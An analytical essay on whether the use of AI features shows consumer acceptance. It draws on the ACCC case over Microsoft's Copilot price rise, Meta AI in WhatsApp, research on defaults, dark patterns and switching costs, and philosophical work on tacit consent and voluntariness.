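In October 2025 the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court. It alleges that they misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them they had to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately left out a third option, the cheaper Classic plan, to get more people onto the more expensive plans. The regulator learned of Classic partly from customers who had found it while cancelling, and also drew on Reddit discussions. Its complaint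 is about what Microsoft told customers. The ACCC's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, said that it did not object to new services or even to the price increase, according to eWEEK's *Australia Targets Microsoft in Lawsuit Over AI-Related 365 Price Rises*.

Subscribers paid A$40 to A$60 a year more than they would have on Classic, depending on the plan and whether they paid monthly. If all 2.7 million renewed for one year, they paid A$108 million to A$162 million extra. These totals are an upper limit on what customers lost that year, because some of them wanted Copilot. The ACCC believes many would have chosen Classic, but it has not said how many.

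### What Microsoft admits and what it disputes

Ten days after the ACCC announced the case, Microsoft apologised in *An apology to our Microsoft 365 subscribers in Australia* (Microsoft, 2025). It said it "fell short of our standards" and could have been clearer with all subscribers, not only those cancelling, about Classic, the plan without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to subscribers who moved to Classic by 31 December 2025.

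Customers had to give up Copilot to get the refund, so people who had never been told about Classic but had since found Copilot useful got nothing back. Customers who ignored the email stayed on the more expensive plan. Microsoft also limited the offer to Australia, although Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 refunds Australia court action* points out that subscribers in the other five trial markets had received similar messages that left out Classic. Microsoft confirmed that some links in the refund emails didn't work at first.

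In court Microsoft has been less apologetic. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, summarises its defence. Microsoft accepts that it raised the prices, that it sent the emails in the words the ACCC quotes, and that neither the emails nor its October 2024 blog post mentioned Classic. It disputes that this misled anyone, for these reasons:

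- Subscribers to software expect it to keep changing. Microsoft calls continual innovation "the essence of a subscription software model", so adding Copilot was an ordinary update.
- Classic was a retention offer, a temporary deal for people who had already started to leave. It would get no new AI features, and Microsoft planned to end it.
- The emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, which was where they would have found Classic.
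- A blog post and a support article in January 2025 did mention Classic.
- The Australian subsidiary is only a reseller, and the US parent wrote the messages.

The argument about retention offers is stronger than it may sound. Phone and insurance companies often reserve a discount for customers who threaten to leave, and few people think they have to advertise it to everyone else. But those customers get a special price, while Classic let people keep the product they had at the price they were already paying. If the court sees Classic as a discount, Microsoft had a reason to mention it only to people who were leaving. If it sees Classic as a continuation of the existing plan, the emails left out the option closest to what subscribers had originally bought.

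The January 2025 publications help Microsoft a little, because the ACCC's example customer renewed three months later and could have read about Classic by then. But the customer would have had to look for it, since the April renewal email still didn't mention it. Maddocks, a firm with no announced part in the case, predicted in July 2026 that Microsoft would have difficulty persuading the court, because Australian courts look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary reader. The court had made no finding at that time.

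Regulators in Europe have also opened cases about the same price rise. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) suspects that Microsoft gave subscribers the information in fragments and moved them to a more expensive plan by default. It thinks the way Microsoft communicated the change may also have been an aggressive practice, one that unduly restricts people's freedom to choose. Segreti reports in *Italy regulator probes Microsoft over Microsoft 365 price hike* that a Microsoft spokesperson said the company would cooperate.

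Microsoft 365 subscribers in Britain got Copilot at no extra charge until their subscription ran out, and then Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) reports that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, is investigating whether Microsoft gave subscribers enough information before they renewed. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* calls the case one of the first to test how UK consumer law applies to the launch of AI products.

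The CMA is separately investigating Microsoft's business software. It has proposed giving the company "strategic market status", which would let the regulator write rules specifically for it. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the regulator is concerned about barriers to switching and is looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot.

| Case | Began | Question | Latest position |
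|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC v Microsoft, Australia | October 2025 | Did the emails mislead by omitting Classic? | Microsoft had filed its defence by July 2026, and the court had not ruled |
| Italian Competition Authority | June 2026 | Could subscribers make an informed choice about renewing? | Under investigation, with no finding |
| CMA, consumer law | July 2026 | Did Microsoft's messages before renewal mislead customers? | Gathering evidence, with an update due by the end of 2026 and no finding |
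| CMA, business software | Proposal in October 2026 | Should Microsoft have strategic market status? | Consultation over, with a decision due by 13 February 2027 |

The dates for the two British cases come from the CMA's case page, *Microsoft* (2026), and its *Proposed decision* (2026). Nobody has yet found that the way Microsoft sold Copilot broke the law, but the company's own admissions show that millions of people received a message about their choices that left out the cheapest way to keep their programs.

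### Why firms bundle AI

Google did much the same with its business software at almost the same time. In January 2025 it stopped selling its Gemini assistant as an extra for Workspace, the package that includes Gmail and Google Docs, and built it into the business plans. Google gave the example of a company on its Business Standard plan that had been paying $32 a month per employee with the Gemini extra and would now pay $14. A company without the extra had been paying $12, so its bill rose by $2 a month per employee.

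Firms have a serious argument for bundling. People can't easily judge an AI assistant from a description, and few will pay $20 a month to find out whether it is useful. If it comes with a program they already have, they can try it on their own documents. Bundling also cuts the price for people who want the feature. An American on the Personal plan who had been paying for Copilot separately could go from paying about $27 a month to $10, although the bundled version has a monthly limit that heavy users will reach. Microsoft adds that it had not raised the US price since launching the subscription in 2013, though the programs had gained many other features.

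The bundle also has an attraction for the firm that doesn't depend on anyone liking the assistant. Suppose that a share *s* of subscribers would buy it separately for $20 a month. The firm then earns 20 × *s* per subscriber from separate sales, while a bundle that adds $3 to everyone's bill earns $3 per subscriber. The two are equal when:

20 × *s* = 3, so *s* = 15%

If fewer than 15% of subscribers would buy the assistant, the firm makes more money by charging everyone. For Google's $2 increase, the threshold is 10%. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the AI for more people and the customers who quit over the price, both of which make bundling less profitable. But it shows that a firm may gain most from bundling a feature when most customers don't want it.

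Demand for Copilot seems low when businesses have to buy it separately. In January 2026 Microsoft told investors that it had sold 15 million seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid add-on to ordinary business subscriptions. It had about 450 million paid business seats of Microsoft 365 then, so around 3% of them had Copilot. The figure is nearly a year old and has probably grown. It is also weak evidence of what employees want, because their employers decide whether to buy. But somebody chose to pay for those seats, whereas most of the 84 million consumer subscribers received Copilot with a subscription they already had.

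The two figures don't show that only 3% of home users want Copilot, because home users pay much less for it and may use it for different things. The 84 million figure contains no information about demand. Microsoft could learn much more by counting the Australians who switched to Classic once it finally told them about it, although even then, people who did nothing stayed on the more expensive plan.

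The case for letting people try AI supports a free trial, but it doesn't justify everything Microsoft did. British subscribers got a free trial, since Copilot cost them nothing extra until renewal, and by then they knew much more about whether it was worth £25 a year. Microsoft could have asked them then. Instead it renewed their subscriptions at the higher price unless they objected, so it also charged people who had tried Copilot and disliked it, had never opened it, or hadn't read the email. How many people stay with a firm's default is a large question, but few firms would bother to choose the default if it made no difference.

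### Meta AI in WhatsApp

WhatsApp is free, so Meta had no price to raise when it added its assistant, Meta AI, and used the app's layout to promote it instead. Beignon and colleagues collected a screenshot of WhatsApp's search bar, which people used to find contacts and old conversations and which now also leads to the assistant. In 2025 Meta brought the assistant to WhatsApp in Europe with a round button on the main screen that users couldn't remove. Meta responded to complaints by saying that using Meta AI was optional.

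That is true in the sense that nobody has to press the button, but it's much harder to leave WhatsApp to avoid it. Someone who dislikes a word processor can switch to another and take most of their files, but a messaging app is only useful if the people they talk to use it too. Meta can therefore irritate its users a good deal before they leave. In May 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. Meta had put it into apps that more than three billion people open, so the number reflects the size of the audience as well as interest in the assistant.

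Competition authorities took up the case because Meta was using one very popular product to promote another. In July 2025, Italy's authority began investigating whether Meta had abused a dominant position by installing its AI assistant in WhatsApp. It worried that Meta would give the assistant an existing set of users whom rival firms could not reach, and that these users would become reluctant to switch as the assistant learned more about them.

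Meta soon gave the authorities a second reason to worry by changing the terms under which businesses connect to WhatsApp. From January 2026, providers of general-purpose chatbots could no longer offer them there. OpenAI and Microsoft had been running their assistants on the app. Companies that used a bot only to serve their own customers, such as an airline answering questions about flights, could carry on. Meta said that the chatbots had strained a system designed for other purposes, and that people could still get rival assistants from app stores and websites.

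In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the terms broke EU competition rules. Meta disputes this view, which is not a final finding.

The change of terms matters to users as well as to rivals. Before it, people who wanted an AI in WhatsApp could choose among several, so their use of Meta AI was some evidence that they preferred it. Once the others have gone, their use of Meta AI shows only that they wanted some assistant within the app or pressed the button by mistake.

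### The reversals of 2026

Microsoft began removing some AI from Windows in 2026. On 20 March Pavan Davuluri, its head of Windows, promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", beginning with Notepad, Photos, Widgets and the Snipping Tool. Windows Latest interpreted this as an admission that the company had gone too far (*Microsoft removes the Copilot branding throughout Notepad*, 2026).

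Microsoft's removal of Copilot branding affected some apps more than others. The Snipping Tool lost its Copilot button, which users could never turn off, and PC Gamer's *Microsoft is removing Copilot branding from Photos, Notepad and more* reports that its AI functions seem to have gone entirely. In Notepad, mostly the name changed. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding in Notepad for Windows 11 for everyone* (2026) found that the AI functions remained after the word "Copilot" was removed. Notepad is now less cluttered for people who disliked the advertising, but the change doesn't help anyone who wanted a text editor without AI.

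Another withdrawal that spring had a different purpose. Microsoft had been letting people at subscribing organisations use a basic version of Copilot inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote without a Copilot licence. It stopped on 15 April 2026, according to Purdue University's notice to staff and students, *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*. Unlicensed users kept Copilot in Outlook and the separate web chat, but using it inside the other four programs now required a paid licence.

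Microsoft offered the feature free, waited while some people built it into their work, and then began charging for it. People who had ignored the button lost nothing, but those who had come to rely on it had to ask their employer for a licence or do without. The change therefore does not look like Microsoft backing down because users didn't want the feature.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, went furthest in letting people refuse AI features. In December 2025 its new chief executive announced that Firefox would become an AI browser, which angered many Firefox users, who tend to care about privacy and control. In February 2026 Mozilla released a version with a page of AI settings. One switch blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including any added later, and stops the pop-ups that promote them. Users can also block only some features, such as by keeping translation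 but turning off the sidebar chatbot.

The switch solves a problem that Beignon and colleagues had while writing their paper. Their online editor began suggesting AI corrections, which they could dismiss, but they couldn't tell whether they could still do so after the next update. Mozilla says updates will preserve a user's choice, so users need to refuse only once.

Firefox's switch for turning off AI features is still an opt-out, so people get the features unless they know the settings page exists and use it. Mozilla also has a commercial reason to offer the switch, since Firefox has a small market share and can win over people who are tired of AI in larger browsers. Microsoft and Meta have less to gain from such a switch, because their users find it much harder to leave.

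## Does using a system show that people accept it?

Meta reports a billion monthly users of its AI assistant, and Microsoft has given Copilot to most of its 84 million home subscribers. Both figures measure behaviour. To infer what people want from their behaviour, economists use a method that dates to 1938, when the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed what is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference.

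The axiom is a rule about consistency. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should never buy the other at prices that would still let her afford the first. Let *p* be the prices when she buys bundle *x*, and *p′* the prices when she buys a different bundle *y*. Then:

if *p·x* ≥ *p·y*, then *p′·x* > *p′·y*

Here *p·x* is the cost of *x* at prices *p*. If she bought *x* when she could have afforded *y*, she prefers *x*, so she should buy *y* only when she can't afford *x*.

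Suppose a customer has $6 a month to spend on banking, and teller visits and machine withdrawals cost $1 each. She makes four visits and two withdrawals, although one visit and five withdrawals would also have cost $6. The bank then raises the price of a visit to $3 and makes the machines free. Her old mix now costs $12 and the second mix costs $3, so she moves to the machines. Her choices are consistent with each other, but the switch doesn't show that she likes the machines better, because she can no longer afford her old mix.

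Inferring preferences from choices also requires three conditions that the axiom assumes. The observer has to know which options the customer had. The customer has to know them too, and have a fair idea of what each is like. Her tastes have to stay the same between the choices that the observer compares. For example, an Australian who renewed Microsoft 365 without knowing about the cheaper Classic plan didn't choose Copilot over that plan.

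The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised two deeper objections. In a 1993 paper, he argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing the reasons behind them. He described a dinner guest who takes an apple when the basket holds two but leaves it when only one remains, so that somebody else can have it. Her choices seem inconsistent, though her taste for apples is the same. Sen had also pointed out in the 1970s that people sometimes act out of commitment, against their own interests. For example, a shopper may queue for a cashier to protect the cashier's job, even if she finds the self-checkout quicker and easier.

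Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. His example is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. Romeo would have preferred to run away with her, but he didn't know that he could. Hausman still thinks choices are useful evidence, provided the observer knows what people believed when they made them.

This objection applies to people who avoid AI as much as to people who use it. A customer who refuses a bank's chatbot because she remembers its button menus from 2020 may be wrong about what the new one can do. Her refusal shows that she expects it to fail, and she might prefer it if she knew how well it worked.

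### What a push costs one customer

The effect of a push is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a customer values her bank's human service at $10 a month and its AI channel at $6. A rival bank offers service worth $9 to her, but moving there would cost her $5 in time and trouble, so leaving is worth only $4. She picks the human. The table shows what happens when the bank changes the terms:

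| What the bank does | Human | AI | Leaving | She picks | Her gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | Human | 0 |
| Charges $5 for the human | 5 | 6 | 4 | AI | −4 |
| Removes the human | – | 6 | 4 | AI | −4 |
| Removes the human and cuts its price by $5 | – | 11 | 4 | AI | +1 |
| Keeps the human and gives $5 off for using the AI | 10 | 11 | 4 | AI | +1 |

After any of these changes, she uses the AI for everything. A manager who looked only at usage would judge them equally successful, although she is $4 worse off in two cases and $1 better off in the others.

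The cases where she gains are the best defence of push policies. If the human really costs the bank $5 more to provide than the AI, and the bank passes on the whole saving, she is $1 better off with the AI even though she likes it less, because the human was worth only $4 more to her. She breaks even if the bank passes on $4, and loses if it passes on less. The usage figures would be the same in all three cases, so a bank that makes this argument has to show its prices as well.

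The fee and the discount create the same $5 gap between the two channels, and she responds to both in the same way. But she ends up with a service worth $6 under the fee and $11 under the discount. Economists who study only how customers respond to relative prices would miss this difference, though the Dutch bank customers who read about a €10 charge or a €10 discount plainly felt it.

The bank can do this to her because leaving is expensive. If switching cost her nothing, the rival would be worth $9 to her, and she would go there as soon as the bank charged her $5 or removed the human. She would stay if the bank cut its price by $5, because the AI would then be worth $11. When leaving is easy, the number of customers who stay helps to tell these cases apart. It is still an imperfect measure, because a price cut of $3.50 would keep her at the bank even though she would be slightly worse off.

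A customer who values the AI at $9 and the human at $7 was already using the AI, so he loses nothing when the bank removes the human option. AI usage is then 100% whether most customers preferred the AI or the human. The bank could have learned how many preferred each from its records before the change, when both were available at the same price.

### Settings that choose for people

Even when nobody charges a fee or closes a channel, people's choices can be a poor guide to what they want. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour from "normative preferences", which represent the person's real interests. They list five things that make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing, and choices between a burden now and a benefit later.

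Evidence on passive choice comes from four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Employees had the same options under both rules. They can't have strongly preferred both saving and not saving, so at least half were going along with whatever the company had set.

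People may follow a default because they take it as advice or because they keep putting off the change. Beshears and colleagues explain the delay with a small calculation that also fits an unwanted AI feature. Suppose that finding the right setting costs 4 units of effort on the day a user does it and saves her 6 units of annoyance afterwards. She counts anything that isn't happening today at half its value. Planning to do it tomorrow looks worthwhile:

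−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

Doing it today does not:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

The next day she does the second calculation again, so the feature stays on. She would say she means to turn it off, but the firm would count her as a user.

At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would raise their savings within two months, but almost none did. Economists usually trust what people do over what they say, because saying something commits them to nothing. Beshears and colleagues think what people say deserves some weight, particularly when they feel confident about their choice.

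In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people to measure how strong defaults are in general. Each dataset compared people's uptake of an option when they had to choose it with their uptake when it was set in advance. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). When people had just two options, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

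The effect varied widely. Forty-six of the 58 comparisons found a clear increase, ten found no clear effect, and two found a decrease. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. The researchers also checked whether small studies with striking results had made defaults look stronger than they are, as often happens in research on a method. The check suggested that, if anything, larger effects were missing from the literature.

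Suppose an AI feature has an average default effect. If it starts switched off, 40% of people turn it on. If it starts switched on, 67% leave it on. Assuming that nobody picks an option just to defy the default, this splits the users into three groups:

- 40% want the feature whatever the default is.
- 33% don't want it whatever the default is.
- 27% go along with the default.

A firm that switches the feature on by default can truthfully report that 67% of its customers use it, but only 40% have shown that they want it by choosing it whether it starts on or off. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, examine what economists can infer when arbitrary details of how a choice is presented change the result. People who choose the same thing under either default reveal their preferences. Here they make up 73% of customers, and 40 of those 73, or 55%, prefer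 the feature. To infer what the remaining 27% prefer, a researcher needs further assumptions, such as that they resemble everyone else.

Defaults can also hide demand. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that set no effective default and told new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its savings plan. About 95% made a choice in time. Enrolment was between the levels under opt-in and automatic enrolment, and slightly closer to the latter. Many people who would never have got round to signing up therefore did want to save. The same may be true of an AI assistant that users have to find and switch on. That gives firms a fair reason to ask customers whether they want it, but not to decide for them.

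### Screens that make refusing difficult

Deceptive patterns have a similar effect, except that the designer works against the user. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how much these designs increase sales. They offered Americans a plan to protect their data and guard against identity theft, and randomly varied the screens. One group could accept or decline. Another saw a mild deceptive pattern, with a recommended button for accepting and a vague one for other options. A third saw an aggressive version, with more screens to get through before refusing. Participants believed they would be spending their own money, but nobody paid and the researchers explained the deception afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

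Some participants gave up and left the experiment, so Strahilevitz (2022), in slides for California's privacy regulator, also calculated the results with those people counted as refusals:

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who left as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild deceptive pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive deceptive pattern | 42% | 37% |

Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 11% of each group would have taken the plan if the screen had been neutral. On the stricter count, the design therefore produced roughly 56% of the sales in the mild group and 70% in the aggressive group. A company using the aggressive design would have had almost four times as many subscribers as one using a neutral screen, even though no more people wanted the plan.

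Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested such designs on people during their ordinary browsing. Participants installed a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie notices they saw. Hiding some of the options behind an extra click, a very small form of obstruction, raised apparent consent more than any other design. Changes to colours and layout had less effect.

People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the notice had no deceptive pattern. Many users will agree to data collection when refusing is easy, so the design doesn't explain every acceptance. In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues report the objection that people who care enough can and will get past deceptive screens. That may be true, but usage figures also include everyone who didn't care enough that day.

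### Satisfied or stuck

Several studies had found that customers who use self-service are more loyal than customers who don't. Banks could take this as a sign that people like their machines, or as a sign that they find it harder to leave. Buell, Campbell and Frei (2009), in *Are Self-Service Customers Satisfied or Stuck?*, tried to separate the explanations using records of 26,924 customers at a large American bank. They knew three things about each customer:

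- how many transactions the customer made in 2003 through tellers, phone agents, cash machines, the automated phone line, online banking and online bill payment
- how satisfied the customer was with the bank overall, from 1 to 5, in a phone survey within a day of a visit to a branch
- whether the customer still had an account at the end of 2004, by which time about 6% had left

The researchers sorted the self-service channels by how much work a customer would have to repeat after switching banks. Cash machines and phone menus work much the same way at every bank. Online banking takes some learning, and anyone who pays bills online has to enter all the details again.

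Bank customers who made all their transactions through online banking and bill payment were about 3.3 percentage points more likely to stay than similar customers who used only staff, a large difference at a bank that loses 6% of its customers in a year. The difference was the same to one decimal place after researchers adjusted for satisfaction, though it should have shrunk if people stayed because they liked self-service. Heavy self-service users were also no more or less satisfied than people who went to tellers. For cash machines and phone menus, there was no clear difference in loyalty.

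Some customers in the same data did seem to like the machines. Buell and colleagues identified each channel's enthusiasts, the 5% of customers who made the greatest share of their transactions through it. Enthusiasts were more satisfied with the bank than other customers, and their satisfaction didn't change as they used their favourite channel more. The other customers became less satisfied as they made more of their transactions through that channel. The researchers concluded that banks should offer self-service without forcing anyone to use it.

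Their evidence is limited to one bank, and everyone in the survey had just been to a branch, so it probably includes too few people who do everything online. The researchers also inferred switching costs from the loyalty that satisfaction couldn't explain, rather than measuring them directly. That loyalty could have another explanation, because someone who already plans to stay with a bank for years is more likely to bother typing in all her bills.

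In *Cost Structure, Customer Profitability, and Retention Implications of Self-Service Distribution Channels*, Campbell and Frei (2010) followed customers of a large American bank for 30 months. Online banking users were more likely to stay over one, two and three years, even after the researchers accounted for differences between customers who go online and those who don't. But these customers also used branches and call centres more than before, and cost the bank more to serve. Online banking mainly replaced their use of cash machines and the automated phone line. Their rising online use therefore didn't show that they would accept branch closures.

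### Products that their own users would abolish

Pressure to use a product can come from other users rather than the company. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied TikTok and Instagram, which people may use mainly because everyone around them does. More than 1,000 American college students took part in the experiments in 2023, and their answers had financial consequences. For example, a student who said she would close her account for four weeks for $50 might get a real offer, and would have to close it if the offer was at least that much.

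The researchers asked about three situations. In one, the student would quit alone. In another, she would quit knowing that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at her university to do the same for money. In the last, everyone taking part at her university would quit together, including her. These are the average answers of people who used each platform:

| For four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
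|---|---|---|
| Payment they needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed when others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid something for everyone to quit, themselves included, as would 46% of Instagram users. An economist using the standard method would miss this, because they would look only at the top row and conclude that TikTok is worth $55 a month to its users.

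These answers are consistent because they rest on different comparisons. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a student's wellbeing when she and a share *X* of other people use TikTok, and *u*(0, *X*) her wellbeing when they use it and she doesn't. If TikTok didn't exist, her wellbeing would be *u*(0, 0), which the researchers set at zero. The usual measure of what a free app is worth to her is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), the gain from joining when others have already joined. The value to her of TikTok's existence is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0).

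For the average TikTok user, the first difference is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) is about −$79. Being left out while others carry on would be $79 worse for her than a month in which nobody had TikTok. She uses the app because using it leaves her only $24 worse off than that month. The calculation is rough, since closing accounts at one university is not the same as a world without TikTok.

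*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) adds the views of students who didn't use the platforms, 83% of whom would pay to have TikTok switched off at their university and 56% to have Instagram switched off. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they would rather not have. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) compares this to parties that people don't want to attend but feel obliged to because others are going.

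The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which nobody uses out of fear of missing out. Users still valued the apps highly even when everyone would lose them, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them. General dislike of technology companies therefore doesn't explain the results for social media.

The size of the trap is less certain. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to join the experiment, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to do so. When the researchers simply asked users whether they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes, which reverses the experiment's ranking of the two platforms.

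Bank customers can end up in a similar position when their branch closes because other people have moved to the app. AI tools could create the same pressure at work. A translator who would rather work without AI may use it every day because her competitors do and clients now expect the same speed from her. Her subscription would show that she prefers using the tool to losing her clients.

### Software that employees have to use

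Employers often give their staff no choice about whether to use a system. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s, however, assumes that people who think well of a system intend to use it, and that those who intend to use it generally do. Under this model, researchers can treat use as the result of acceptance, and a system that few people use as one that few have accepted.

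Use shows acceptance only if people can decline. When a bank requires its clerks to enter every loan application into one program, all of them use it whatever they think of it, so use can't vary with their opinions. Brown and colleagues tested the technology acceptance model in a bank for this reason. *Understanding technology acceptance in a mandatory environment*, a review of later research, concludes that use inside organisations often doesn't show how people feel about a system.

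Researchers who study mandatory systems therefore look at other signs, such as low morale, resistance and falling productivity, and employers can do the same. Private spreadsheets that staff keep alongside the official program are better evidence of their preferences than the number of logins. So is the number of staff who keep using a tool after the employer stops requiring it.

When an employer buys an AI tool, employees' use of it doesn't necessarily show that they accept it. Employees who open Copilot at work may only be doing what their manager told them to do.

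### Using AI without trusting it

Surveys of the general public show how far use and acceptance can come apart. In a study of 47 countries that the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published in 2025, 66% of people said they used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. At least 20% must therefore have been regular users who were not willing to trust it:

66% + 54% − 100% = 20%

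That is the lowest possible figure. The share of distrustful users was higher if any of the people who didn't use AI regularly were willing to trust it.

People also want more say over AI even where they use it. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55% of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Both surveys are more than a year old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so the percentages have probably changed.

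People who use AI without trusting it aren't necessarily under pressure. Someone may reasonably use a chatbot to draft a letter but not trust it with medical advice. A general question about trust doesn't distinguish this person from a user who would rather avoid AI altogether. But a firm can't use its user numbers to rebut a poll that finds distrust, because many of the people who gave unfavourable answers are among its users.

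### When use is good evidence

Use does tell an observer something about preference when the choice meets four conditions:

- Equal price: the automated channel and the alternative cost the customer the same. If one is more expensive to provide, a price difference equal to the extra cost is also a fair test, because the customer then decides whether the human is worth the money.
- Visible alternative: both options appear together and take the same effort to choose, with nothing selected in advance.
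- Easy exit: customers can move to another provider without losing much time, money or data, so those who dislike both options leave.
- Repeated choice after experience: people have tried both options and can choose again. New credit-card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, according to research cited by Beshears and colleagues, so people's first choices are often a poor guide to what they will want once they know a product.

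American cash machines in the 1980s came close to meeting these conditions. Most customers could still go to a teller, and they kept using the machines week after week once they knew both options. The Filipino job applicants who chose an AI interviewer had a visible alternative and no fee to pay, but they chose only once, and most had never been interviewed by an AI before. Copilot in Microsoft 365 failed the conditions on both price and visibility.

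Even a choice that meets all four conditions shows only which option a person prefers, not that they view AI favourably, as the Philippine experiment also found.

Firms could collect much better evidence of acceptance than they usually publish. A bank could show a random sample of its customers two buttons of the same size, one for the chatbot and one for a person, tell them how long each is likely to take, and repeat the offer every time they get in touch. If the bank employed enough people to serve everyone who chose a person, the share of customers still pressing the chatbot button after a few months would be a reasonable measure of how many prefer it.

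## When does use under pressure count as consent?

A bank that ran this test would learn which channel its customers prefer, but not what they had agreed to. Firms often write terms under which a customer who keeps using a service after a change has accepted the change.

Political philosophers have long argued over the same inference from conduct to consent. In the seventeenth century, John Locke held that people who live in a country give its government tacit consent, which they show by their conduct without stating it. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the ocean and dying, so he doesn't consent to the captain's authority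 by staying on board.

A bank customer has more choice than Hume's passenger, because she chose to open the account and can leave after some paperwork. But she may have joined when every town had a branch, in which case she agreed to use the bank but not to the way it now operates. Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. The closest equivalent is someone who opens an account with a bank that has never had branches.

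Hume also wrote that staying can imply consent only where a person "imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". A customer who never noticed that her bank had moved her to another account could leave at any time, but her staying doesn't show that she consented to the move.

### Bad options and voluntary choices

Most customers under pressure have more choice than Hume's passenger and less than they would like. Philosophers disagree about whether their choices are voluntary.

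The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether bad options make a choice involuntary depends on why they are bad. If nature limits the options, the choice is voluntary, as when someone walks because she can't fly unaided. If other people limit them, the choice is still voluntary as long as those people acted within their rights.

Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on how desirable each person is, from A to Z. The two As marry each other, so the Bs have one fewer option, and so on down the alphabet. The two Zs can marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other 25. Nozick says they marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose someone else. He draws the same conclusion about a worker who must take a job or starve.

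Serena Olsaretti, a political philosopher, rejects this in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). On her definition, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard. She illustrates the difference between freedom and voluntariness with two cities:

- Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert and wants to leave, but she would die on the way. Nobody stops her, so she is free to go, yet she stays non-voluntarily.
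- Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that nobody can cross. She isn't free to go, but she stays voluntarily because she likes living there.

Hirose, in *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, a review of the book, sets out the libertarian reasoning that Olsaretti attacks:

1. An employer who acts within his rights doesn't infringe the worker's rights.
2. If he doesn't infringe her rights, he doesn't make her unfree.
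3. If he doesn't make her unfree, she acts voluntarily.
4. Therefore, she acts voluntarily whenever he stays within his rights.

Olsaretti thinks step 3 is false. The worker is in Daisy's position, because nobody is stopping her from refusing the job, but she can't live without it.

De Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that on this view a person can be forced without anyone forcing them. But the two sides use the idea of voluntariness for different purposes. Nozick uses it to decide whether an exchange was legitimate. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, a reply to a critic, says she uses it to decide whether people should bear the consequences of their choices. Both can therefore be right about the same customer. A bank may have wronged nobody by closing a branch, but it may still be unfair to tell a customer who can't use the app that her difficulties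 result from her own choice.

In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) criticises Olsaretti's theory but accepts most of it and makes it more exact. He points out that people act on the options they believe they have. In his example, a robber threatens a bank manager with a gun that turns out to be empty. She could have refused without being shot, but she opened the safe because she thought she would otherwise die, so she acted non-voluntarily. A customer who believes she has no way to reach a person may be in a similar position even if the website lists a phone number somewhere.

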